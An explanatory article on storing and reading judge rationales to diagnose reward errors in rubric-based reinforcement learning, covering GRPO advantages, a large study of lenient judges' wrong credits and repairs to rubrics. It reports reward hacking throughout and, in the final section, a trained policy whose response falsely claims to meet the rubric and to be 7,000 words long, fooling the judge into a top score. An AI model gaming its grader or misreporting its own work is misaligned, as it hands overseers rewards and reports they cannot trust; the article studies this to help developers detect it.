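# Using logged reward rationales to diagnose reward errors during post-training

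## What a judge writes down and what a training run can store

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then use post-training to make the model follow instructions, reason correctly and avoid harmful output. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, each response receives a number called a reward, and a training algorithm makes the kinds of response that earn high rewards more likely. The model being trained is called the policy.

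For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward, for instance by checking the answer to a sum against the known answer. No such program exists for medical advice or essays, so developers often have a second language model, called a judge, grade them. Many judges also write a few sentences explaining each score. This text is called a rationale, critique or explanation, and a training run can store it. Rewards are often wrong in ways that nobody notices until the policy has learned something undesirable, and stored rationales are one place to look for such errors early.

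### How scores train a policy

Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward methods, reduces the field to one loop. A language model generates an output, a reward model evaluates it, and a learning strategy uses the evaluation to change the language model. One widely used learning strategy is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs an extra network about as large as the policy to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. For each prompt it samples a group of responses from the policy (64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*) and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. If the responses earn rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the group-normalised advantage of response $i$ is

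$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response gets this same advantage. Training makes those tokens more probable when the advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative, within limits on how much one update can change the policy.

An advantage is therefore relative to the group. A reward of 0.5 produces a positive advantage in a group that averages 0.3 and a negative one in a group that averages 0.7. The formula uses only the judge's numerical rewards, so the rationale has no direct effect on the policy.

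### Scalar reward models

For years the usual source of that number was a scalar reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs only a number. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, describe the standard construction. Developers take a pretrained language model and attach a small new network, the reward head, that turns the model's internal state into one score. The training data consist of prompts $x$, each with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, as chosen by a human or a stronger model. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, converts the two scores into a probability that the preferred response wins:

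$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}}$$

Fitting adjusts the model until this probability is high across the dataset. A score gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of winning and a gap of 3 to 95%. Adding 10 to every score would leave every probability unchanged, so a single score from such a model has no fixed meaning.

Preference data record which response won but not why, so a reward model can learn to reward any feature that tends to accompany winning. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) note that it is difficult to tell whether a reward model has learned people's actual preferences or superficial features of the data, and they cite a bias toward longer responses as a known case. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticize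 "unexplainable scalar scores".

### Critiques before scores

Several research groups adopted the same remedy in 2024. In May, Ye and colleagues had a separate language model write a critique of each response, appended the critique to the response, and trained a scalar reward model on the combined text. They estimated that one high-quality critique was equivalent to about 40 ordinary preference pairs. In August, two papers had the reward model do the writing itself. The model of Ankner and colleagues writes a critique and then scores the prompt, response and critique together. On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 response pairs with known winners, this raised accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points for one with 70 billion. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that writes out a check of the solution and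 then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The probability of the token "Yes" serves as the score, so the model needs no reward head. In November, Yu and colleagues trained a model on critiques it had written itself, after discarding those that contradicted human preference labels. This removed the need for a stronger model to supply the critiques.

Systems that write text about a response and also give a score or verdict are called generative reward models. Their inventors mostly wanted more accurate scores, but the text also gives a developer something to read. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a man cancels a $60 cable package and pays for Netflix at $10 and a bundle of two other services that cost $10 each before a 20% discount. The solution prices the bundle at $8, as if the two services cost $10 together, and concludes that he saves $42 instead of $34. A scalar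 verifier scored this solution 0.999 out of 1. The generative verifier wrote that the bundle should cost $16 and gave a score of 0.0015. A training log with only the 0.999 would have given no hint that the solution had misread the price.

Scalar reward models remain in use. The open-source training library verl supports rule-based, scalar and generative rewards, and mixtures of them, according to verl's *Reward Loop*.

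### Rubrics and the weighted reward

Many judges now grade against a rubric, a list of written requirements for a response to one particular prompt. Each item on the list is a criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall, the last covering common mistakes. The rubric's author also gives each criterion a weight. In the set-up of Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the judge marks criterion $k$ as met ($g_k = 1$) or not met ($g_k = 0$), and the reward is

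$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so the response earns their credit by not meeting them. When all the weights are positive, $R$ is the share of the total weight that the response earns. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models that answer questions about images, uses the same weighted share for its positive criteria, but a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit.

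The training judge, which some papers call the verifier, is the judge whose grades become the reward. A rubric splits its work into small decisions, each with its own written standard. A rationale for one of these decisions is much easier to check than a general one such as "the response is clear and helpful", because a reader can compare it with the exact requirement it is supposed to address.

### Reasons before the verdict, reasons after it

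A language model writes text one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so the order in which a judge writes its rationale and its verdict matters. In the grading template of Mahmoud and colleagues, the judge fills in an "explanation" field and then a "criteria_met" field for every criterion. This is rationale-first grading, and the explanation can influence the verdict. Letta's *Rubric Graders*, the documentation of a grading tool from a company that builds software for AI agents, uses the opposite order, with "score" first and "rationale" second. In this verdict-first grading, the judge writes the explanation to justify a score it has already given, so the explanation cannot have caused the score. The explanation may still describe the response accurately, but it is weaker evidence of how the judge reached the score.

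Reasoning models complicate the distinction because they produce a long stretch of working text before their visible answer, and the provider may hide that text. OpenAI's documentation for one of its graders lists a setting for how much reasoning the judge should do, while the output that the grader uses is a number. If a judge has already reached its verdict in hidden reasoning, a template that looks rationale-first produces something closer to a verdict-first explanation. Even fully visible output can have more than one layer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes generative reward models that write a chain of reasoning ending in critiques and a preference, and it treats the critiques as distinct from the full chain. Later analysis is harder if a log stores all of this together as "the judge's output".

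A rationale is faithful if it includes the factors that determined the verdict. It can be unfaithful whether the judge writes it before or after the verdict, and in experiments some judges' explanations have left out factors that affected their scores.

Averaging can also make a score differ from what a single rationale suggests. Zhang and colleagues usually sampled 32 rationales per solution and averaged their scores, because any single rationale may contain a mistake. For one wrong solution to a problem about the equation of a line, the rationale they print finds the algebra error and ends in "No", but the averaged score was 0.438, so some of the other samples must have leaned toward "Yes". A log that stored only the printed rationale with the averaged score would mislead readers about how the solution was graded.

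### What to keep in the log

A useful log has one record for each criterion of each response, with the following fields.

| Field | Use to a developer |
|---|---|
| Training step | Dates the error and links it to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy at that step |
| Prompt | Supplies the request that the response was answering |
| Response | Allows a person or another judge to grade again |
| Criterion | Gives the standard, word for word, with its weight |
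| Verdict | Separates the decision on this criterion from the total |
| Rationale | Gives the judge's stated reason for the verdict |
| Score | Preserves the number that actually entered training |
| Judge version | Separates changes in the policy from changes in the judge |
| Judge prompt | Preserves the instructions and the order of rationale and verdict |

The last two fields are easy to forget. If developers swap the judge or edit its instructions halfway through a run, the average reward may jump even though the policy hasn't changed, and without these fields the jump looks like learning.

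Keeping only the score discards most of the information needed for a diagnosis. A developer with the username looput (2025) had a milder version of this problem while working on verl. With only the output and the score on record, it was difficult to tell a genuine failure from odd behaviour by the reward model, so the developer added the known correct answer to the stored data. A score alone can also hide a broken grader. OpenAI's score grader converts any non-numeric output to 0, and Letta's tool returns 0.0 with an error message when grading fails. Unless the log also includes the judge's raw output, a reader can't tell whether a zero came from a terrible response or a crashed grading call.

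Training software can already store what a judge writes. In verl-omni, a library related to verl, the function documented in *Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score.genrm_ocr* returns the judge's reply along with the score. For Tinker, a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines, *RL Training Outputs* lists the files that a run produces. One file holds averages for each training iteration, another has a line of rewards and measurements for each response, and a third contains full transcripts with grading details. By default, the third file includes the content of only four groups of responses per iteration. A debugging command in the same software prints [the grader's input and output](#).

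That kind of limit comes from the number of explanations. Mahmoud and colleagues counted 12,956 criteria across 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt, and sampled 16 responses to each prompt during training. One prompt therefore produces roughly 415 verdicts, each with an explanation. At that rate, five passes through their 12,519 medical training prompts would generate about 26 million explanations. Nobody will read more than a small fraction of them, so a developer needs either a good way to sample records or another model to sort them.

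### Four kinds of reward error

Random noise is the least harmful kind of reward error. The judge grades the same response differently at different times, for reasons unrelated to its content. This slows training, but the undeserved rewards and penalties tend to cancel out over many groups. Grading the same response several times reveals the noise.

Systematic misjudgment means that the judge errs in the same direction whenever some feature is present, for instance by favouring long or confident responses. Comparing the training judge with a reference judge, which is stronger or independent, can reveal this. Mahmoud and colleagues tested candidate training judges against the majority vote of three leading models on medical responses. One candidate, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was lenient. It gave credit that the majority refused in 37.1% of all its decisions, and refused credit that the majority gave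 in only 1.0%. Symmetric noise could produce such a ratio only if the responses met fewer than 3% of their criteria. The reference models can also be wrong, and they may share some of the training judge's biases, so disagreement with them is strong evidence of error but not proof.

In a criterion misreading, the judge applies a criterion as if it asked for something else or something less. Misreadings are often systematic too. They deserve their own name because the mistake can be identified by checking the criterion's text, and rewording the criterion may fix it. A wrong credit occurs when the training judge marks a criterion as met and stronger reference judges mark it as not met, whatever the cause.

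The remaining kind of error is in the rubric. The judge may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something important, such as a penalty for false statements. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics they examined rewarded a response for containing something. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong.

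Reward hacking occurs when training exploits systematic misjudgment, criterion misreading or an omission in the rubric. The policy's reward rises, but its performance on what the reward was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because these errors depend on features of the response, and reinforcement learning is very efficient at finding features that raise the reward. Training can't exploit pure noise, because no feature of a response predicts when noise will raise its grade.

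### One wrong credit, followed through the arithmetic

In an invented example, a prompt asks how to treat a headache at home, and the rubric has three criteria. "Names the drug and its maximum dose" has weight 5, "explains when to see a doctor" has weight 3, and "uses plain language" has weight 2. The policy produces four responses. All four recommend paracetamol, explain when to see a doctor and use plain language, but none states a maximum dose, so each should score (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5.

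Response A includes the sentence "Do not exceed the recommended dose." The judge marks the weight-5 criterion as met for response A and grades the other three correctly.

| Response | Drug and maximum dose (5) | When to see a doctor (3) | Plain language (2) | Reward given | Reward deserved | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met (wrong credit) | met | met | 1.0 | 0.5 | +1.73 |
| B | not met | met | met | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
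| C | not met | met | met | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| D | not met | met | met | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so response A gets an advantage of 0.375/0.217 ≈ +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.125/0.217 ≈ −0.58. With correct grading, all four rewards would be 0.5 and every difference from the mean would be zero. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes that any group with equal rewards yields no useful advantage, and the software from Thinking Machines drops such groups before training. These four responses therefore train the policy to write more like response A only because of the judge's mistake.

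The weight of the misread criterion does not affect the size of this push. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when a group contains only two reward levels, a response at the higher level has an advantage of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of responses at the higher and lower levels. Here that is $\sqrt{3/1} \approx 1.73$. If all four responses had missed only the weight-2 criterion, and the judge had wrongly credited it once, the rewards would have been 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, with the same advantages. The advantage is larger when a wrong credit is rarer in its group, so one wrong credit among 16 otherwise equal responses would produce an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87.

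These figures depend on details of the algorithm. In the headache example, dividing by the sample standard deviation, as *Save Your Saturated Data* does, gives +1.5 and −0.5. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares training rules that handle the standard deviation differently, and a rule that doesn't divide by it would give +0.375 and −0.125. All of these variants push the policy toward response A.

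Suppose a developer later reviews this training step. If the log stores only scores, it contains 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The scores would be the same if response A had stated the maximum dose correctly, so the developer would naturally conclude that the policy had found a better answer. If the log also stores the responses, the developer could find the error by grading them all again, but nothing in the log gives a reason to start with this group.

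A log of verdicts lets the developer narrow the search to one criterion, then open response A, look for a dose and find none. The developer can also count verdicts over many steps, and might see the share of responses credited with meeting the weight-5 criterion rise from 5% to 60%. But real learning would produce the same rise, so someone still has to check the responses themselves.

A log of rationales might contain this entry for response A: "Names paracetamol and tells the reader not to exceed the recommended dose." Comparing the entry with the criterion shows that the judge accepted a warning about dosage in place of the dose. The developer can search for other rationales that mention a "recommended dose" and reword the criterion to require a figure in grams. Rewording would probably not help if the judge had instead written that the response gives a maximum of 4 grams a day, because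 the judge would have invented that content. If the judge had written only "The criterion is met", the rationale would add nothing to the verdict. And if another feature of response A, such as a confident tone, had actually caused the verdict, the plausible sentence about dosage would lead the developer to fix the wrong thing.

Suppose also that none of the four responses warns against combining paracetamol with heavy drinking, and that the rubric has no criterion about alcohol. The judge then gives no verdict and writes no rationale about it, so the omission doesn't appear in any of the three logs.

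## Misread criteria in medical and science training: 53,447 wrong credits sorted by cause

In a May 2026 study, Mahmoud and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI compared criteria with judges' rationales for 53,447 wrong credits. They used language models for the comparison because there were too many to read by hand.

### Four training runs and a panel of reference judges

All four runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Two runs used medical prompts and two used science prompts. Within each pair, one run used a weak judge, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The other settings were identical, so differences within a pair come from the judge or from chance. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so chance could plausibly explain small differences.

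The reference judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, three leading models from different companies. This panel received the same grading instructions as the training judges. The test that showed Qwen3-30B-A3B was lenient used responses to 1,000 prompts per domain. In that test, both training judges agreed with the panel's majority more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B did. The table gives shares of all decisions.

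| Training judge | Domain | Agrees with panel | Credits what the panel refuses | Refuses what the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Both judges wrongly give credit more often than they wrongly withhold it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on grader errors, describes this as the usual pattern for rubric judges.

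### The exploitation rate

A judge's accuracy before training gives little idea of how much a policy will later gain from its mistakes. To measure that gain, Mahmoud and colleagues graded responses to 300 evaluation prompts from successive checkpoints. At each checkpoint they took the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit from the training judge. The exploitation rate is the share of those criteria that all three reference judges marked as not met:

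$$\text{exploitation rate} = P(\text{all three reference judges refuse} \mid \text{training judge newly credits})$$

A single reference judge who accepts the response keeps the case out of the count, so the measure omits many doubtful credits.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

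The starting rate of 39% is a share of the credits given, while the weak judge's 10.3% rate of wrong credit is a share of all medical criteria. This accounts for most of the difference, because the untrained policy earned only about 30% of the available credit. With the weak judge's error rates, about 30 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 33.5 criteria in every hundred would be marked as met, and 10.3 of those 33.5, or 31%, would be wrong credits.

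The policy trained under the weak judge improved at first. In medicine, its score under unanimous panel grading rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450, although the training judge's reward peaked much later. The pattern was similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained under the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. Under the weak medical judge, exploitation also rose by about 25 percentage points in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem is not limited to small policies.

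These exploitation rates depend on the panel being right. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per domain, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, but the strong judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, about as well as the panel members. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored about the same (80.5 and 80.3). So when the panel and the strong judge disagree, the experts' labels give little reason to side with the panel, and some of the strong judge's supposed wrong credits may be defensible.

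The 26-point rise under the weak judge is harder to dismiss, because the same panel graded every checkpoint and a constant bias in its grading would not produce such a rise. Also, the late decline on HealthBench came from a different grader using different rubrics.

### From a disagreement to a diagnosis

An exploitation rate of 65% is a good reason to stop a run, but it doesn't show a developer what to repair. To find out, Mahmoud and colleagues used the judges' rationales. For each wrong credit, they gave GPT-5.4 the criterion, the training judge's rationale for marking it as met, and the three reference judges' rationales for marking it as not met. They told GPT-5.4 to reply with one sentence that began "The verifier failed because it" and named the structural requirement the training judge had failed to enforce, without mentioning the topic. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, then assigned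 each sentence to a category in a taxonomy, with "other" as an option.

The ban on mentioning the topic makes it easier to recognize the same error across prompts. Every prompt has its own rubric, so a criterion about potassium may appear nowhere else in the data. But a judge can make the same error, such as ignoring the second half of a requirement, in questions about potassium and planetary orbits. In one of the resulting sentences, the judge "verified the presence of a recommendation but not the accompanying explanation".

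| Failure type | Share | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Missing conjunct: the criterion requires A and B, and the judge accepts A alone. Incomplete enumeration: the criterion requires a number of items, and the judge accepts fewer. |
| Implicit content treated as explicit | 34.6% | Inferred content: the response never makes the required claim, and the judge infers it. Missing support: the response makes the main claim without the required reason, contrast or qualification. |
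| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | Concept substitution: the judge accepts a related concept as the required one. Topical alignment: the judge accepts text on the right topic without checking the specific claim. |

These shares add up to 100%, so they exclude anything that the sorting model put under "other".

One criterion from the medical rubrics illustrates several of these errors. It requires the response to state that during pregnancy the volume of plasma, the liquid part of blood, increases more than the mass of red cells, and that this dilutes the blood. If a response makes the comparison but never mentions dilution, a judge that gives credit has missed a conjunct. If the response says only that mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy because the blood becomes thinner, the judge has to infer the comparison between plasma and red cells to give credit. If it says that the heart pumps more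 blood, a judge that gives credit has substituted a related fact. A judge would credit a response that merely recommends iron-rich food only if it was matching topics.

The types overlap. The credit for "Do not exceed the recommended dose" in the headache example fits both partial satisfaction and concept substitution. Sorting the credits again could easily reverse the order of the first two types, whose shares differ by only 1.4 points. It is safer to conclude that none of the three types dominates, and that in all of them the judge gives credit for less than the criterion requires.

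The mix of types stayed stable over training and was similar for both judges. This suggests that the policies benefited more and more from kinds of leniency the judges had from the start, rather than from new kinds. The sorting procedure could have contributed to the stability, since any fixed set of broad categories hides changes within a category.

Judges with a similar mix of errors can still fail on different criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 human-labelled verdicts about research reports and the work of coding agents. The errors of three leading judges, closely related to the models on Scale AI's panel, overlapped by only 16.1% on average for research reports and 20.6% for coding. That favours the unanimity rule, because three judges that rarely make the same mistake are less likely to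 all refuse a deserved credit.

### What the rationales contributed

Mahmoud and colleagues found the wrong credits by comparing verdicts, which did not require the logged rationales. They used the rationales only afterwards, to diagnose the errors. How much the rationales helped with the diagnosis is unknown, because the study has no ablation (a repeat of the procedure with one component removed). The obvious ablation would give GPT-5.4 the criterion and the response without any rationales and check whether it named the same faults.

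GPT-5.4 did not see the response, so it could not check the four rationales against it. Suppose the training judge wrote that a response lists three symptoms when it lists only one. GPT-5.4 would see one rationale with a count of three and three with lower counts, and would probably classify the case as incomplete enumeration. But the judge invented content, an error that has no category in the taxonomy and that a clearer criterion would not prevent.

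GPT-5.4's instructions were also to identify "WHY the verifier was fooled", and the required opening words left it no way to reply that the training judge was right. GPT-5.4 was on the panel too, so in every case it was explaining a mistake it had helped to identify.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares a judge with clinicians on whether medical chatbots' answers are complete, uses a broader sorting scheme. It covers cases in which the judge is too harsh, for instance by demanding clinical depth that a patient doesn't need, or too lenient, for instance by accepting a generic "consult your doctor" as sufficient. The scheme also separates missing an omission from detecting it but rating it minor. Both errors produce the same verdict, so a developer needs the rationale to tell them apart. A clearer standard of severity might help a judge that underrates omissions, but a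 judge that misses them needs help finding them.

People who read rationales have found some of the same faults. Peng and colleagues compared leading judges' justifications for wrong verdicts with human reasons and identified two main kinds of failure. These were partial satisfaction, the largest type in the Scale AI data, and requirement expansion, in which a judge requires something the criterion does not include, such as particular wording. Mahmoud and colleagues could not have found requirement expansion, because they diagnosed only cases in which the training judge gave credit. Yet their weak medical judge withheld deserved credit about two-thirds as often as it gave undeserved credit, and those errors also distort the reward.

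*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring what rationales add. People labeled 506 verdicts on which judges had disagreed. In the cases that divided four strong judges, the majority vote was right 69.5% of the time, and the best single judge, OpenAI's o3, was right 79.9%. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, then read the four judges' rationales and gave their own verdicts. Accuracy rose to 85.4%, but this procedure accepts a verdict only when both models agree, and setting aside the cases on which they differ probably raises accuracy by itself. The 5.5-point improvement over o3 alone therefore probably overstates what the rationales added.

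### Turning a failure type into a repair

More than a third of the wrong credits were for partial satisfaction, the most common fault, even though the judges in these runs already had the instruction a developer might add to prevent it. Their grading template required them to mark a criterion as met only if the response met every part of it, with an exception for lists of examples introduced by words such as "including".

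Stronger wording may help some judges. The prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) tells the judge to give no credit for partial satisfaction, to treat "at least", "only" and "every" as different requirements, and to look for meaning and evidence instead of overlapping keywords. Peng and colleagues tested their own strict prompt, which required each criterion to be satisfied explicitly and completely. On coding tasks it raised the balanced accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the Scale AI runs, by 8.5 points, but on research reports it lowered the same model's accuracy by 2.6 points. Kimi K2.6, which was more accurate to begin with, lost 9.2 points on coding. A strict prompt can evidently make a lenient judge too demanding, so a developer should test it on labelled examples from the same domain before training with it.

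Another repair is to split compound criteria. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that judges asked a compound question often focus on the most salient part. For coding agents, it replaces one question about correctness with separate questions about the task's requirements, the output format and signs of errors. Accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.4% with each question alone, and 78.3% with all three together. The gain is small, but splitting also makes the log easier to read because each rationale needs to address only one requirement.

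Implicit content is less clear-cut because some instructions permit it. The default judge prompt of *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, allows a response to satisfy a criterion implicitly, through context or tone. Under that rule, some of the credits that Mahmoud and colleagues count as inferred content would be correct. Before counting such a credit as a judge error, a developer has to decide whether the criterion requires an explicit statement and write that decision into the rubric.

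The number of criteria graded per call can also affect accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues had the judge grade all of a prompt's criteria, about 26 on average, in one call. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was right 82.2% of the time when it graded one criterion per call, but only 70.4% when it graded the whole checklist at once, although it wrote its reasons first in both cases. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison with medical experts, however, separate calls changed agreement by less than 1.5 points. Because separate calls would mean about 26 times as many calls, a developer should measure the benefit before switching to them.

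### How many rationales a person would have to read

One medical run produced 26 million rationales, or about 55,000 for each of its roughly 475 training steps. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take 72,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work.

A random sample is much more manageable. If a fault occurs in a fraction $f$ of records, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen records all lack it is $(1-f)^n$. To see the fault at least once with 95% probability, a reader needs $(1-f)^n \le 0.05$, which gives

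$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-f)$ is close to $-f$ when $f$ is small.

| Frequency of the fault | Records to read for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The sample has to come from many different prompts. Twenty-six rationales about one response are not 26 independent chances to find a fault.

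Wrong credits made up 10.3% of the weak medical judge's verdicts, so by this formula 28 random records would very probably include at least one. The reader might still miss it, because a rationale for a wrong credit can sound reasonable. To recognise the error, the reader has to compare the criterion with the response, which takes far longer than ten seconds if the response is long or the subject is technical.

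Faults confined to a single criterion are much harder to find by reading random records. The judge grades each criterion of each prompt only 80 times in the whole run, 16 times in each of the five passes. Even if it gets all 80 wrong, a reader would need almost a million random records for a 95% chance of seeing one of them. A developer who suspects a particular criterion should filter the log for it. Otherwise, the developer needs a way to group similar errors across criteria, as the topic-free sentences do.

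Sampling works far better once a reference panel has separated out the wrong credits. The rarest of the three main failure types accounts for 29.4% of them, so a random sample of nine has a 95% chance of including it. One person reading a few dozen cases could have discovered all three types in an afternoon. The automated sorting of 53,447 cases was useful for comparing the mix of types between checkpoints and judges, which requires more than a few dozen cases.

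### Correct rationales for an incomplete rubric

Misread criteria are only part of what went wrong in these runs. Mahmoud and colleagues also had the panel compare responses from the policy trained under the strong medical judge with responses from the untrained base model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it. When judging without the rubric, the panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7.

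| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that most of the rubrics' weight is for things a response should contain. During training, the policy went from earning 27.6% of this weight to earning 42.5%. For criteria that penalise errors and unwanted content, the share fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and credit for safety disclaimers rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

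All 26 million rationales in such a run can be correct, and a developer who reads them and agrees with every one could still end up with a worse policy. For example, the judge might write in one rationale that the response advises the patient to see a doctor, and in another that it lists three symptoms. If the response also makes a false claim and no criterion concerns accuracy, the judge has no reason to mention it.

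The rubric-free judges' preference for the base model may come partly from their prompt, which told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. The HealthBench result gives the rubric explanation some independent support. HealthBench rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults, compared with 8.6% in the training rubrics, and on HealthBench prompts the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is still correlational. They did not add the missing penalties and train again.

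*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal in medical training and attributes it to summing the criteria into one reward. Under a sum, a response can miss the one decision that matters and regain the points with unrequested advice. The researchers tested this by keeping the wording of every criterion and changing only how the reward combined them. They measured appropriateness using physicians' criteria not used in training. The untrained model scored 54.1, and the model trained on the usual sum scored 26.0. The score was 34.9 when criteria were grouped and a group earned credit only if all its criteria were met, and 36.7 when the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single score. Changing the weights or halving the permitted length left the score close to 26.

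Adding up the criteria therefore seems to account for about a third of the loss in medicine. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points. Missing criteria could explain much of the remaining loss, and both causes could be at work. A rationale about one criterion shows neither which criteria are missing nor the effect of adding up the existing ones, so someone reading a log faces the same problem either way.

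Finding an omission takes a different method. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for writing and refining rubrics, generates a response designed to satisfy the current rubric and has a reviewer list what the response still lacks. Another model discards items that matter only for one way of answering and turns the remaining valid ones into new criteria. This could catch a missing warning about alcohol. It seems less suited to the fault in the Scale AI rubrics, which already had too few penalties for errors and padding, because a reviewer looking for missing components will tend to add more things to include.

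### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that uses neither rationales nor a judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write a response. They then calculate the log-probability the policy assigns to that response with the rubric in its instructions and without it. The difference is the self-internalization gap. If training is teaching the policy to follow the rubric without being given it, the gap should close.

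This works only if the responses written with the rubric stay good throughout training, and they did. In the weak-judge medical run, they earned between 0.75 and 0.83 under unanimous panel grading at every checkpoint. Even the untrained policy earned 0.75 with the criteria visible, compared with 0.25 without them.

Across the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak medical judge, the gap stopped closing at step 250, when the panel's score peaked. The two also coincided for the 14-billion-parameter policy, at step 200, but for the 32-billion-parameter policy the gap stopped closing 75 steps before the panel's score peaked. A developer who stopped training at the gap's best point would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, while one who followed the training judge's reward would have lost between 0.45% and 1.81%.

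The gap is a signal to stop training, but it doesn't show which criteria the judge misread. It also measures progress toward the rubric, so it will keep improving while a policy learns to satisfy an incomplete rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, for example, the gap continued to close while the rubric-free judges came to prefer the base model.

Scale AI researchers have since built a training method on a similar comparison. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), the policy without the rubric is the student, and it learns to match, token by token, the probabilities of the same policy given the rubric. The results were comparable to training with a judge, although a stronger judge did better in some settings. Because no judge grades anything during training, the method produces no wrong credits for the policy to exploit and no rationales to store.

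## Judges fooled by responses that claim to be correct

Some policies learn to earn credit by stating that their responses meet the requirements. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found an extreme case in science training. One prompt asked for a derivation of the Boltzmann distribution, a formula for how likely a physical system is to be in each of its states. The response said that "the final Boltzmann distribution is derived", that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it "meets the rubric criteria". The excerpt in the paper contains no formula, yet the judge gave the response 1.000. A response from another policy, which wrote out the formulas, received 0.648. The judge could take in at most 8,192 tokens, and 7,000 English words usually need more than 9,000, so it couldn't have read a response of the claimed length in full.

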